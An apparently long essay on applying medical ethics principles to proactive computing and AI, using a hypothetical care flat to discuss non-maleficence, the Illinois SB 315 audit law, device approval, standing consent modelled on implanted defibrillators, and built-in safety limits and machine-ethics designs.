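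Networks can do a lot of harm that nobody intends. Loke cites research showing that an outsider can infer people's private activities at home from the rate of network traffic, even when the devices encrypt everything they send. A burglar might work out when the resident goes to bed, although the manufacturer meant well and took a sensible precaution. Venter and colleagues were also inconsistent about intent. Elsewhere in the abstract, they approve of testing to ensure that new drugs "will do no harm", which depends on a drug's effects, not its maker's intentions.

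The other difficulty is that all four definitions still concern a user or the use of a computer, although Venter and colleagues had argued that nobody is using these networks when they act. Medical ethics separates the person who has the duty from the person who benefits from it, and making the same separation would easily repair the definitions.

| Principle | As Venter and colleagues define it | Reworded for people who design, install or run a network |
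|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The user's right to decide what should happen in a given situation | Let the people it affects decide what it may do to them |
| Beneficence | An expectation that people will use the computer to do good | Run it for their benefit, including when they need help |
| Non-maleficence | An expectation that nobody will use the computer with bad intent | Take reasonable care not to harm them, whatever anyone intends |
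| Justice | An expectation that the use of the computer will be fair | Share the benefits and risks fairly among them |

### A fifth principle

Thirteen years after the Linköping conference, a European group applied the same four principles of medical ethics to AI. In *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared six earlier statements of AI ethics, which contained 47 principles in total, and concluded that the four principles covered most of this material "surprisingly well".

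The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the headings are so broad that almost any decent aim would fit under one of them. Beneficence had to cover both human dignity and a good environment for future generations, and non-maleficence covered both privacy and an AI arms race. But Floridi and colleagues defined non-maleficence better than Venter and colleagues had, by including accidental as well as deliberate harm. They also noticed that the six statements left it unclear whether developers or the technology itself should avoid doing harm.

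They then asked whether people are the patients who receive AI or the doctors who prescribe it. They answered that people can be either, but that a small fraction of humanity designs the technology for almost everyone else. For this reason they added a fifth principle, explicability, which combines intelligibility (how does it work?) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?). In the care flat, the resident should be able to learn that a threshold exists, what it does, and who chose it.

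Intelligibility was arguably part of the four principles already, since a patient cannot give informed consent to something she does not understand. Accountability is a bigger addition, because even if a care company tried sincerely to follow the original four, outsiders could not tell whether it had succeeded. Floridi and colleagues therefore proposed a European agency to evaluate and supervise AI products, perhaps similar to the European Medicines Agency, and a system for monitoring products after release, as regulators do with drugs.

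Monitoring after release is important because tests before it are usually too small to detect rare accidents. Suppose the care company tries out its network in 100 flats for 30 nights, or 3,000 nights in all, and nothing serious happens. If the chance of a serious accident on any one night is *p*, then:

chance of no accident in the trial = (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

When *p* is one in a thousand, this is about 5%. A clean trial is therefore reasonable evidence that accidents are no more common than that, but it cannot show that they are much rarer. At one serious accident per thousand nights, a thousand flats would have 365 serious accidents a year.

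### What makes doctors follow the principles

Venter and colleagues' strongest point, near the end of the abstract, is that the clinical principles, though imperfect, have practical value for two reasons. Society has built them into institutions such as professional bodies, clinical review boards and government agencies, and practitioners have internalised them, so a doctor follows them even when nobody is checking. Venter and colleagues admit that their evidence for internalisation is anecdotal. They find neither the institutions nor the internalisation in computing, and add that the community at large has resisted such institutions. They say there are plenty of examples of this resistance but give none.

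Besides punishing people, institutions work out what principles mean in particular situations. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, describes how high-level principles have to become more specific norms and then practical requirements. In the care flat, the principle might be to avoid harming the resident, the norm to avoid leaving her home open to strangers while she sleeps, and the requirement to keep the door locked until somebody at the monitoring centre has listened to the flat. Almost everyone accepts the principle, but many people could reasonably reject the requirement, because it needs night staff and might delay an ambulance crew. Mittelstadt points out that agreeing on a principle does not mean agreeing on the rules derived from it, so each step needs its own justification.

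In hospitals, much of the work of applying ethical principles is done before a patient arrives. According to Mittelstadt, clinicians seldom appeal explicitly to high-level principles. They mostly work within policies and precedents that already take those principles into account.

Some evidence suggests that ethical principles achieve little without such support. Mittelstadt cites a study which found that the ACM's code had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis in which the mere existence of a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only when organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them. The ACM can expel members, but they can keep working because writing software requires no licence.

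### How AI development differs from medicine

Mittelstadt was responding to at least 84 initiatives that had published principles for AI. He argued that principles would achieve less in AI than in medicine, because AI development lacks common aims, a long professional history, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability.

Venter and colleagues had largely conceded the last two points when they concluded that computing would have to change significantly before anyone could apply the principles. Mittelstadt's argument about aims is more damaging because he disputes the shared purpose they started from. Doctors and patients broadly want the same thing, he writes, whereas developers, users and the people AI affects may not. Companies owe their main duties to shareholders, and no one in AI development starts with the priority that a patient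 has in medicine, so ethical decisions become a competition between interests.

But Mittelstadt accepts that hospitals face commercial pressure, and that strict regulation stops this pressure from overriding patients' welfare. Medicine's common aim is therefore partly a product of law. He also accepts that a principled approach could count as a success if similar legal duties emerged for AI.

His point about history can also support a more hopeful conclusion. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, stressed a paternalistic duty to do patients good, and respect for their autonomy became prominent much later. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed atrocities by doctors in Nazi Germany, and American rules on research followed abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Medicine took more than a century to develop its present institutions,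 often after a disaster. Their absence from computing in 2005 is therefore weak evidence that computing could not have them, and it would be better to develop them before disasters happen.

Other differences would be harder to remove. A doctor can often see what her decision has done, while the engineer in the care flat may never hear about the nights his threshold affects. AI can also be used in almost every line of work, and its developers come from many disciplines. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats much of Mittelstadt's comparison and asks "on whom" the standards could be imposed.

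Mittelstadt suggested that licensing start with the developers of high-risk systems, and he wanted an ethics for organisations as well as individuals. The care flat needs an ethics for organisations because the manager who decided not to employ night staff is not a developer and would never apply for a licence. The flat is otherwise an easy case, since the resident is much like a patient and the nurse who sets her medicine schedule already belongs to a regulated profession. The medical analogy probably fits the kind of network that Venter and colleagues had in mind better than it fits AI in general.

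### Independent audits in Illinois

Mittelstadt also recommended independent ethical auditing, and Illinois has since written a form of auditing for AI companies into law. Its governor signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, but Illinois is the first state to make them hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from relying on what companies report about themselves.

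The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, such a company must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risks" and have an auditor check whether it complies. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must also assess whether the company has made senior staff responsible for compliance and given them the power to achieve it. The care company needed a similar arrangement when several people could each blame another for the threshold.

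The arrangement is still much weaker than drug approval. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that auditors check companies against the companies' own standards. The framework must describe how a company defines the thresholds at which a model might be dangerous, but the company chooses those thresholds, just as the care company chose its threshold for falls. The audit happens once a year, and the auditing provisions give the auditor no power to hold back a model.

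Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can impose them. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. The law may still have more influence than its penalties suggest, because lawmakers estimate that the three states represent about 40% of the American AI market (Capitol News Illinois, 2026).

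The Act would hardly affect the care flat. A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human supervision. If a faulty update turned off the heating in a thousand flats on a freezing night, it might seriously injure more than 50 people, but it would not fall into any of these categories. The listed crimes, such as murder and theft, normally require intent, so the Act has some of the same trouble with accidents as the abstract's definition of non-maleficence.

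One part of the Act covers smaller harms. A developer must report within 72 hours if it loses control of one of these very large models and even one person is hurt. This requirement would not cover an ordinary program with a badly chosen threshold.

### Approval of medical devices

The regulation of medical devices comes closer to the drug approval that Venter and colleagues admired. Many devices need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration before they go on sale, and the agency can refuse it. By early 2025, it had authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI. But the standard is not always demanding. Most AI devices reach the American market after the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, often without a new clinical trial.

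The agency also lets manufacturers specify in advance how a device's software may change after approval and how they will test the changes. This would have helped with the fall detector that learned from ambulance crews' scores. The company would have had to state how far the threshold could move, and a setting that unlocked the door whenever the resident dropped a book should have been well outside those limits.

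Whether something counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its manufacturer claims for it. In the care flat, the medicine dispenser might well count, and the fall detector might, depending on how the company advertised it. The front-door lock and the landlord's radiator almost certainly would not. A regulator could examine the dispenser thoroughly and never learn that the computer controlling it also unlocks the door.

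A clinical review board may therefore be a better model for the flat than drug approval, because it examines a whole plan, including what will happen to the people involved. The care company could submit one plan for its thousand flats, covering the threshold, the order in which the devices act and who is awake at night. The board could not foresee the air monitor that the daughter buys a year later, so the company would have to report changes and accidents afterwards.

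Neither the Illinois law nor device approval requires such a board. European Union law will require human oversight of some high-risk systems, but it does not require a board for homes either. Venter and colleagues have therefore seen only part of the change they wanted. Illinois has outside inspectors for a few very large companies but lets those companies write much of the standard, while device regulators apply an outside standard to some of the products in a home. It is even less clear whether engineers have internalised the clinical principles, and no legislature can order them to. A review board with full powers would also have to decide how the company can respect the wishes of a resident who is asleep when the network acts.

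## Personal autonomy when there is no time to choose

The resident of the care flat is asleep when her front door unlocks, so nobody can ask her whether she wants it open. Venter and colleagues treated this as a problem for proactive computing in general. They could imagine such networks satisfying the other three clinical principles, but they thought autonomy was impossible for the user of an unsupervised network.

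### The dilemma

The argument has four steps.

1. A network is ethical only if it respects autonomy.
2. Autonomy is the user's right to decide what should happen in a given situation.
3. A proactive network decides at faster-than-human speed, before the user can.
4. So the user does not decide, and the network seems to be inherently unethical.

"Inherently" is a strong word here because it means no better sensor, kinder company or stricter regulator would help. The argument would also count against airbags, so it probably contains a mistake, though the step about speed looks sound.

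Requiring only that people consider autonomy, as doctors do, would let the care company override the resident whenever it thought the benefit large enough. Venter and colleagues instead reconsidered what autonomy requires.

### Lyotard and the inhuman

They began with a question from the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard: "what if what is 'proper' to humankind were to be inhabited by the inhuman?" They accepted his concern and concluded that proactive computing is ethically acceptable only when it does not cross the boundary between the human and the inhuman. They admitted that this boundary is fuzzy and hard to define in practice.

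Lyotard used "inhuman" in two quite different senses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean François Lyotard* (2018). One is an economic order that values efficiency above all, so that people have to function more like machines or are replaced by them, even in thinking. The other, more hopeful sense is an openness he associated with childhood, when a person has possibilities that nobody can yet put into words.

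Either sense could apply to the care flat. The resident might adapt to the machine by getting up at seven because the dispenser releases her medicine then, or by not stretching on the floor because the radar would report a fall. A network that learned her habits might also impose them on her, for example by dimming the lights at ten on an evening when she wanted to stay up.

The boundary is fuzzy. A pacemaker controls something as intimate as the heartbeat, but hardly anyone regards setting their own pulse as an important human choice. An implant that treats depression by stimulating the brain is more troubling. *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* describes a patient who finds at a close friend's funeral that she is not really sad, because the implant has reacted to her grief as if her depression were getting worse. The lock in the care flat is somewhere between these two, and an engineer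 cannot work out where from Lyotard's question.

Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, draws a firmer boundary by distinguishing three kinds of decision. A driver-assistance system chooses only the means to a goal. A driverless car that takes a detour around a traffic jam also chooses intermediate goals, within a framework somebody has given it. The third kind is to recognise a goal or principle as one's own reason for acting, which Richter thinks only people can do. He would let machines take over almost all decisions about means, and some about intermediate goals if people can interrupt them.

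On this account the pacemaker is harmless, and unlocking a door is also only a means. But the resident cares about both protection from burglars and a quick rescue. When the care company set the threshold, months before the door unlocked, it decided for her how much protection to give up for a quicker rescue.

### Deciding now and deciding in advance

The dilemma's definition of autonomy covers what a person has a right to decide, but not when she has to decide it. If a tenant tells her bank to pay her rent on the first of every month, the bank is carrying out her decision even if it makes the payment while she is asleep. Asking her again each month would mostly add a risk that she forgets to reply.

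Other definitions of autonomy allow for choices made in advance. *The Heart of the Matter* (Burton, Clayville and colleagues, 2019) describes a patient's autonomy as the ability to set the terms of her encounter with medicine. *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence* (Brey, 2006) reports that philosophers often define autonomy as self-governance, which means forming one's own goals and values and being free to decide and act on them. People can set terms and form goals well before they need to act on them. Deciding in advance can also help them reach some goals. For example, a man who wants to stop drinking will probably do better if he decides once than if he reconsiders each time he enters a bar.

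The tenant has given her bank standing consent, which permits a class of actions in advance and can be withdrawn. In the best-known story about deciding in advance, from Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast and orders them not to release him until the ship is out of earshot. When he hears the song, he signals to them to untie him, but they tie him more tightly.

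While the Sirens sing, Ulysses gets the opposite of what he asks for. Yet the crew still seems to respect his autonomy, because they are following the plan he made beforehand. The dissertation *Ulysses Contracts* (2002) defends the original arrangement, arguing that it protected both his autonomy and his plans for the future.

The resident's case is easier than that of Ulysses in one way. He was awake and protesting, so his crew had to choose between his earlier wish and his present one. If the resident agreed last month that her door should open after a fall, and she is now unconscious, she has no present wish that conflicts with the earlier one. The same conflict would arise only if the loudspeaker woke her and she told it to leave her alone.

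Psychiatry faces this harder kind of case. In a BMJ blog post, a supporter of "Ulysses contracts" explains that a person with an episodic illness such as bipolar disorder can use one to specify in writing when she should receive treatment, even if she refuses it at the time. These contracts are highly controversial because she may still be competent when she refuses. Critics call enforcing them strong paternalism, which means overriding a competent person's choice for her own good. Spellecy replies in *Reviving Ulysses contracts* that a proper understanding of planning for the future can justify enforcing some of them as weak paternalism, which protects people from choices that are not fully their own.

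Ulysses also agreed to be restrained under unusually favourable conditions. He designed the restraint himself, Circe had told him exactly what the Sirens would do, and his crew untied him soon afterwards. A care company, by contrast, writes the contract itself, charges by the month, and has a financial reason to keep it going.

### A shock without asking

The implantable defibrillator is a closer comparison. Doctors implant it in people at risk of sudden cardiac death. It monitors the heart's rhythm and responds to a dangerous one with rapid pacing or an electric shock. It has to act without waiting for the patient's permission, because she may faint within seconds.

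Doctors ask patients to consent to having a defibrillator implanted, not to each shock. Richter reports a similar proposal for brain implants that predict epileptic seizures, in which the patient would not consent to each activation. Up to one in six people whose condition calls for an implanted defibrillator refuse it, according to *Enhancing patient acceptance of ICD implantation through structured shared decision making*.

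The quality of this consent varies. *Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators in Poland Compared with other European Countries* reports that 76% of Polish patients had received a full explanation of their treatment options, compared with 64% elsewhere. But only about 50% of the Polish patients had taken an active part in the decision, compared with 54% elsewhere. Evidently, doctors can inform patients well without giving them much say. In *The development of a decision aid for shared decision making*, five of ten Dutch patients felt that they had had no choice or had relied on their doctor's judgement, though this is a very small sample.

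An implanted defibrillator can deliver an unwanted shock even when it works perfectly. A woman who accepted one at 67 to avoid sudden death may be dying of cancer at 73, when a sudden death no longer seems the worst outcome. The device still treats every dangerous rhythm as an emergency. According to *Implantable cardioverter defibrillator deactivation and advance care planning*, up to 33% of patients who die non-suddenly with an active device receive shocks in their last 24 hours.

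Doctors can prevent an implanted defibrillator from shocking a dying patient by turning off its shock function, and since 2010 European and American specialist societies have recommended discussing this option in good time. al Jaff, Egorova and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life*, examined how often doctors turned off the function among 1,606 patients of a Dutch hospital who died between 2006 and 2022. About 29% had at some point received a shock for a genuine rhythm disturbance. Doctors had turned off the function before death for 42%. This proportion grew from 7% in 2006 to 59% in 2022, but most of the increase came before 2015.

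Nobody can turn off a device in time for an unexpected death, so leaving one active is not always a failure. Even when sudden deaths and deaths from unknown causes are excluded, doctors had turned off the shocks for only about half of the patients. A third of all deactivations took place on the last day of life. *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator in Japanese patients with end‐stage heart failure* (Nakazawa, Suzuki and colleagues, 2020) found that 12 of 51 patients who died of worsening heart failure had their devices deactivated.

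Some patients presumably want to keep the shocks until the end, and respecting their autonomy means leaving the device on. But many never knew they had a choice. In a European study cited by al Jaff and colleagues, only 25% of patients knew, when they received the device, that they could later have the shocks turned off. Cardiac Rhythm News' *Two studies report on missed opportunities to avoid painful shocks* describes a survey in which 21% wrongly believed that deactivation would stop the heart at once, a belief that makes patients unlikely to ask for it.

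Telling every patient everything is also an incomplete answer. In *Octo- and nonagenarians' outlook on life and death*, 87% of patients in their eighties and nineties had never discussed with their doctor what turning off the shocks would involve, but 40% did not want to discuss it under any circumstances. A doctor can respect that wish and still mention once that the option exists.

Withdrawing consent can also be slow. Pullman and Hodgkinson, in *The Curious Case of the De-ICD*, describe a man who asked doctors to remove his defibrillator. It had saved his life at least twice, and the doctors warned him that without it he would almost certainly have a potentially lethal cardiac event within two years. He was competent and did not change his mind, yet the ethics consultation lasted more than eight months. Some delay is understandable when the request involves surgery and the likely result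 is death, but those reasons would not excuse a care company for taking eight months to disconnect a lock.

### What standing consent needs

An implanted defibrillator acts faster than its owner can decide, often while she is unconscious, but few people would call it inherently unethical. Acting before a person can choose therefore does not make every proactive network unethical. A network can respect autonomy if the person agreed beforehand to what it does, and the main difficulty is establishing whether she really agreed.

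The patient has agreed only to a rule, and tonight's shock is still the device's doing, which affects who answers for the result. *Closed-Loop Brain Devices in Offender Rehabilitation* quotes Philipp Kellmeyer and colleagues on people whose implants control epileptic seizures without involving them. They think such a person has some responsibility for consenting to the system's consequences but is not accountable for any particular seizure. Similarly, a resident who accepts the door rule does not become responsible for a burglary. Her consent permits the company to run the network, but the company still has to run it carefully.

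Before a woman agrees to a home network that unlocks her door when its radar detects a fall, she should know what the network will do and how often it will be wrong. She doesn't need to know how the radar works. Once she knows how many missed falls and needless unlockings to expect at each threshold, she can choose a threshold herself. The commandments, the ACM code and the clinical principles all leave that choice open, perhaps because no single answer suits everyone. A woman with a night porter downstairs could sensibly choose a different setting from a woman who has been burgled.

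The resident also needs a real alternative. Brey quotes the computer scientist Marc Langheinrich, who warned that getting consent from people who have only one option "comes dangerously close to blackmailing". His example was a public building that people may enter only if they accept completely unacceptable practices. Three of the Dutch defibrillator patients described their decision as one between life and death, but the doctor did not cause the heart disease, and she offers the only remedy she has. A care company that refuses to detect falls unless the resident also accepts the automatic lock has created the hard choice itself, and it could easily sell the two separately.

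Consent also needs limits. "Open the front door after a suspected fall, but only if I have not answered the loudspeaker, and lock it again after half an hour" describes a class of actions she can picture. "Take any steps necessary for my safety" would cover a camera in the bathroom. Limits also help the company, because its engineers can test whether a door locks after half an hour.

Finally, she must be able to withdraw her consent, and somebody should remind her that she can. Al Jaff and colleagues found that 11% of the patients they studied had their defibrillator replaced in the last year of their lives. Each replacement was an obvious occasion to ask whether the patient still wanted shocks, and *Implantable cardioverter defibrillators at the end of life* reports that Dutch guidelines suggest raising the question when the battery needs changing. The care company could do the same whenever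 it changes the battery in the wristband. Withdrawing should take her a minute, and she should keep the heating and the medicine dispenser if she does.

### Gaining control by giving it away

People can consent to things that leave them less free. Brey examined this problem in ambient intelligence, which fills people's surroundings with sensors and processors that recognise them and respond to their needs. He thought it paradoxical that people are supposed to gain control of their surroundings by giving control to machines.

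Brey borrowed two ideas of freedom from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Negative freedom means acting without interference from others, and positive freedom means being one's own master. (Brey later swaps the labels, so it is safer to describe each effect in plain words.)

Ambient intelligence can increase freedom by making things easier to control. Brey's example is a stereo that starts when its owner snaps her fingers. Somebody who finds it hard to stand up might otherwise have to go without music. But ambient intelligence can also let other people's interests override the owner's. A car might keep its door shut because the driver has stopped in a no-parking zone, enforcing the state's rules against the car's owner. Brey cites a proposal that such objects should at least have a manual override.

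Brey doubted that better engineering would remove these losses of control. A smart object that predicts its owner's wishes badly will often act against them, while one that predicts them very well may use methods too complex to explain to her. If it predicts that she wants two hundred bottles of Chardonnay and she disagrees, she has to distrust either the machine or herself. Brey thought that she loses control in both cases.

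This is a good argument against machines that infer what people want. It is much weaker against a defibrillator, which applies a rule the patient accepted and does not guess her wishes. A door lock could work the same way. Brey's deeper worry is that a person who relies on a machine's judgement has given up some of her own, even when the machine is right. (The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek goes further, arguing that technology always helps to shape people's choices.) The resident can partly guard against this loss of judgement by stating her wishes before the network has learned anything about her.

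### Visitors and passers-by

Brey also noticed that many plans for smart surroundings assume a single user who owns everything. A smart home can also affect visitors, so a defibrillator is a poor comparison because its shock stays almost entirely within one body.

Richter points out that a smart home could mistake visiting grandchildren jumping around for an old person's fall, and might even call an ambulance. The grandchildren in the care flat have not agreed to the radar either, and they are too young to consent. A home carer is old enough to consent, but she has to enter the flat to do her job, so her consent would be close to the kind that worried Langheinrich. The grandchildren and the carer could learn about the radar from a notice on the front door, but they would still have no real alternative.

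Even when a system can ask everyone in a room what they want, their answers may differ. Brey expects a shared heating system to calculate some average of its users' preferences. If a resident likes 24 degrees and a night carer likes 18, the average is 21, which neither of them chose.

Passers-by are in a worse position. The driver behind a truck that brakes for a shadow has no opportunity to refuse, and standing consent cannot cover her. Societies already impose some risks without asking each person, such as the risk that cars pose to pedestrians. This is tolerable because the rules apply to everyone, drivers need licences and insurance, and voters can replace the legislators who wrote the rules. The same reasoning may justify emergency braking on public roads, but that is a collective decision and does not give the driver behind the kind of say that the resident can have over her own front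 door.

### Networks that change after consent

A patient who agrees to a device consents to what it does at the time. If the device then adapts, her consent may gradually come to cover something she has never considered. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57% of the researchers raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control when a brain implant adjusts its own stimulation. One of them thought that patients might object more to automatic changes in their mood than to automatic control of a tremor, because a tremor does not feel like part of who they are.

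For the care flat, limits on change would solve much of the problem. The resident could agree to let the network adjust its threshold as long as it unlocks the door needlessly no more than 12 times a year. The company would have to ask her again before raising that limit.

This works because the lock does not affect her ability to answer, whereas a brain implant might. Suppose a stimulator slowly makes a patient more cheerful and more reckless, and her doctor asks whether she is happy with the new setting. She says yes, but the setting may be the reason. Turning the implant off before asking does not obviously help, since her depression could then influence the answer. Richter notes that it is hard to say whether doctors should seek consent during stimulation or with the device off. Researchers have given such questions little attention. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* found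 that most of the studies it reviewed had obtained consent, but only five also examined how patients made the decision.

### People who can no longer judge

Ulysses recovered his judgement once the ship had passed the Sirens, and could then have told his crew they had done wrong. A person with bipolar disorder can usually revise her contract between episodes, but a resident with advancing dementia may never again be able to review what she agreed to.

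Suppose she accepted the network two years ago, when she understood it well, and now cries whenever the loudspeaker speaks to her at night. Her consent is good evidence of what she valued then, and perhaps she foresaw that she would need the network most when she could no longer explain why. But that consent is a weak reason to frighten her every night. If she tells a nurse to turn it off, it is hard to know whether she is withdrawing her consent or only wants the noise to stop. The company could try a quieter way of checking on her before anyone has to choose between her earlier and present wishes.

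Often a relative has to decide. According to *‘You can’t start a car when there’s no petrol left’*, family members make more than half of the requests to turn off defibrillators, and they may be under undue pressure if doctors never discussed deactivation with the patient. In the flat, the decision would probably fall to the resident's daughter, who knows her best. But the daughter also benefits from the network, because it spares her from having to sleep there.

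## Limits built into the machine, and people who supervise it

The daughter can sleep in her own home only if the network is reasonably safe with nobody watching it. An engineer can try to make it that safe by building limits into the devices, and the care company can also pay people to supervise the network at a pace they can manage. Either way, people make most of the moral judgements before or after the door unlocks.

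### A safe outer limit

Tennenhouse mentioned a modest version of built-in limits. His controller would guarantee only that a system stays within rough bounds known to be safe. Inside those bounds, it could use statistical methods or rules of thumb whose results nobody could predict in detail. The engineer would have to prove that the system stays within the bounds, but would not have to prove anything about each decision it makes there.

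The algorithm that calculates a child's doses in an automated insulin pump may be complicated and may adapt to her over time, but a much simpler piece of software can stop the pump from delivering more than a fixed maximum.

Suppose that one unit of insulin lowers a girl's glucose by 3 millimoles per litre, that her target is 6, and that anything below 4 is too low. (The figures are invented.) She is asleep with a glucose of 7, but a faulty sensor reports 16. The algorithm calculates:

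dose = (16 − 6) ÷ 3 = 3.3 units

This dose would lower her glucose by 10 from a level of only 7, so she would be in serious danger well before it took full effect. If the pump can deliver only 1 unit an hour, the first hour's insulin would lower her glucose to 4, ignoring everything else that affects it. That is borderline low, but there is still time for an alarm to wake a parent.

But if the fault lasts three hours, the pump can deliver 3 units without exceeding its hourly limit, so the limit only slows the overdose. The engineer also needs to limit the total, for example to 1 unit of automatic correction until somebody checks the reading with a finger-prick test.

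The manufacturer sets the most insulin the pump can deliver, and the clinic and the parents usually set a lower maximum for the child. These choices are value judgements as well as medical ones. A low maximum protects her from dangerously low glucose overnight, but it leaves her glucose too high after a large supper, and years of high glucose can damage her eyes and kidneys. An adult who lives alone might want a lower maximum than a child whose parents sleep next door.

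A limit lets the engineer guarantee how much insulin the pump tries to deliver, but not how much glucose is in the girl's blood, which is what her parents care about. After an afternoon's swimming, one unit of insulin might lower her glucose by 5, from 7 to 2, with the pump well within its limits. If she is ill and needs 3 units an hour, the limit withholds insulin she needs. If the tube blocks, the pump counts doses that never reach her.

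Engineers can also simplify a machine's surroundings until its built-in limits are adequate, which Loke calls "enveloping". A dishwasher can work without understanding kitchens because it washes inside a waterproof box, and a separate lane could do something similar for driverless cars. Loke warns that enveloping may be too restrictive for connected devices and is not proven to solve their ethical problems. A home is difficult to envelop because people bring in devices that manufacturers did not plan for. In the case of the cold bedroom, the heating was safe in the room its manufacturer imagined, until the daughter added an air monitor.

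### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), Moor, the philosopher who had earlier described policy vacuums, sorted machines by how much ethics they contain. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions help or harm people, even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or security built into its design, like a cash machine that limits daily withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent would apply general principles to many situations and find a reasonable answer when they conflict. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, intentions and free will.

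The insulin limit is an example of implicit ethics. The pump has no means of considering whether to exceed its maximum. Moor thought researchers should not settle for implicit ethics, because robots would need more ethical ability as they became more autonomous. The case of the girl who went swimming supports his view, since a machine that understood why the limit existed might have lowered it that night.

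But a pump that could override its maximum for a good reason could also override it because of a faulty sensor, and the maximum would then no longer protect the girl. It seems safer to let explicit reasoning make the pump more cautious than the fixed limit requires, but never less.

Moor also distinguished between how well a machine decides and whether it should decide at all. He wrote that a robot might be good at choosing somebody's next meal, but that she could still justifiably prefer to choose for herself. In the care flat, the dispenser might correctly predict that the resident would sleep better without her evening whisky, but that would not justify letting it lock the cabinet.

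### Rules and outcomes

Some of the first explicit designs used the clinical principles. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes MedEthEx, a 2006 program that derived general rules from training cases. If a patient refused an antibiotic that could save his life, MedEthEx advised the nurse to try again to change his mind, because he might not have foreseen the consequences. The nurse could ignore the advice. Nobody tested the program with users in a real setting.

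A related system, EthEl, reminded patients to take their medicine. According to Loke, it had to decide when to accept a refusal and when to tell the person overseeing the patient's care. A learning program used examples to produce the principle that EthEl should challenge a patient's decision if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare.

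This is sensible, but somebody still has to decide what counts as severe. A resident who skips a mild painkiller can be left alone, while one who skips her heart medicine for a week probably needs a visit. Many cases fall between these, and the people who chose the examples may never have considered them. Loke doubts that anyone could write rules for every situation in which a robot should persist.

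Other designs put a "governor" between a plan and its execution. The governor compares each plan with a set of rules and blocks any plan that breaks one. Nallur reports that an early version based on formal logic had trouble even with simple contradictions between rules and situations. The designer also has to choose the rules in advance, so a governor may not help in a situation she did not foresee.

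Engineers can check some of this before a machine goes into use. In model checking, they build a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, then test whether any sequence of events in the model violates a stated property. Nallur cites a team that took four days to verify four properties of an unmanned aircraft. That is reasonable before a first flight, but far too long if circumstances change in the air and the check has to be repeated.

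An outcome-based design predicts the result of each possible action and chooses the action with the best result. Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* argues that this kind of ethics is much easier to build into a robot than an ethics of duty or virtue. Nallur's main example is a small humanoid robot that Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield programmed with Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. Every few seconds, a "consequence engine" simulated what would happen if the robot continued its plan. Predicted harm to a person received the largest penalty, and the engine interrupted any plan that scored badly.

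The difficulty is in setting the penalties. Suppose the care flat's network can respond to a suspected fall by unlocking the door, or by leaving it locked and sending for a neighbour with a key. In a year there are 12 false alarms and 2 real falls. An engineer sets a penalty of 2 for each needless unlocking and 10 for each delay after a real fall. Unlocking the door then adds up to 12 × 2 = 24 points a year and sending for the neighbour adds up to 2 × 10 = 20, so the network sends for the neighbour. If the engineer had set the penalty for delay at 13, sending for the neighbour would total 26 points, and the network would unlock the door.

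Adding up the penalties is itself a moral choice. Loke contrasts this utilitarian method with one inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, which chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst possible penalty is 2 for unlocking the door and 10 for waiting for the neighbour, so a Rawlsian network would unlock the door, whereas the utilitarian one kept it locked based on the same figures. Nallur also warns that a small mistake in the code for the penalties could reverse a robot's priorities.

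Perhaps the person affected should choose. Loke describes an "ethical knob" that would let a car's passenger set how much the car favours her safety over a pedestrian's. One objection is that everyone might choose the selfish setting and leave society worse off. This is a serious objection on a public road but a much weaker one in the care flat, where the resident bears most of the risk from her own door. She could reasonably control a similar setting for the lock, even if drivers should not have one for emergency braking.

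### What a dilemma can test

Nallur compared ten implementations of machine ethics. Researchers had evaluated three of them with users and five in simulations, and four had neither. He says the most popular method was to give the machine a moral dilemma, usually the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one. Its makers considered the implementation a success if the machine resolved the dilemma in a particular way.

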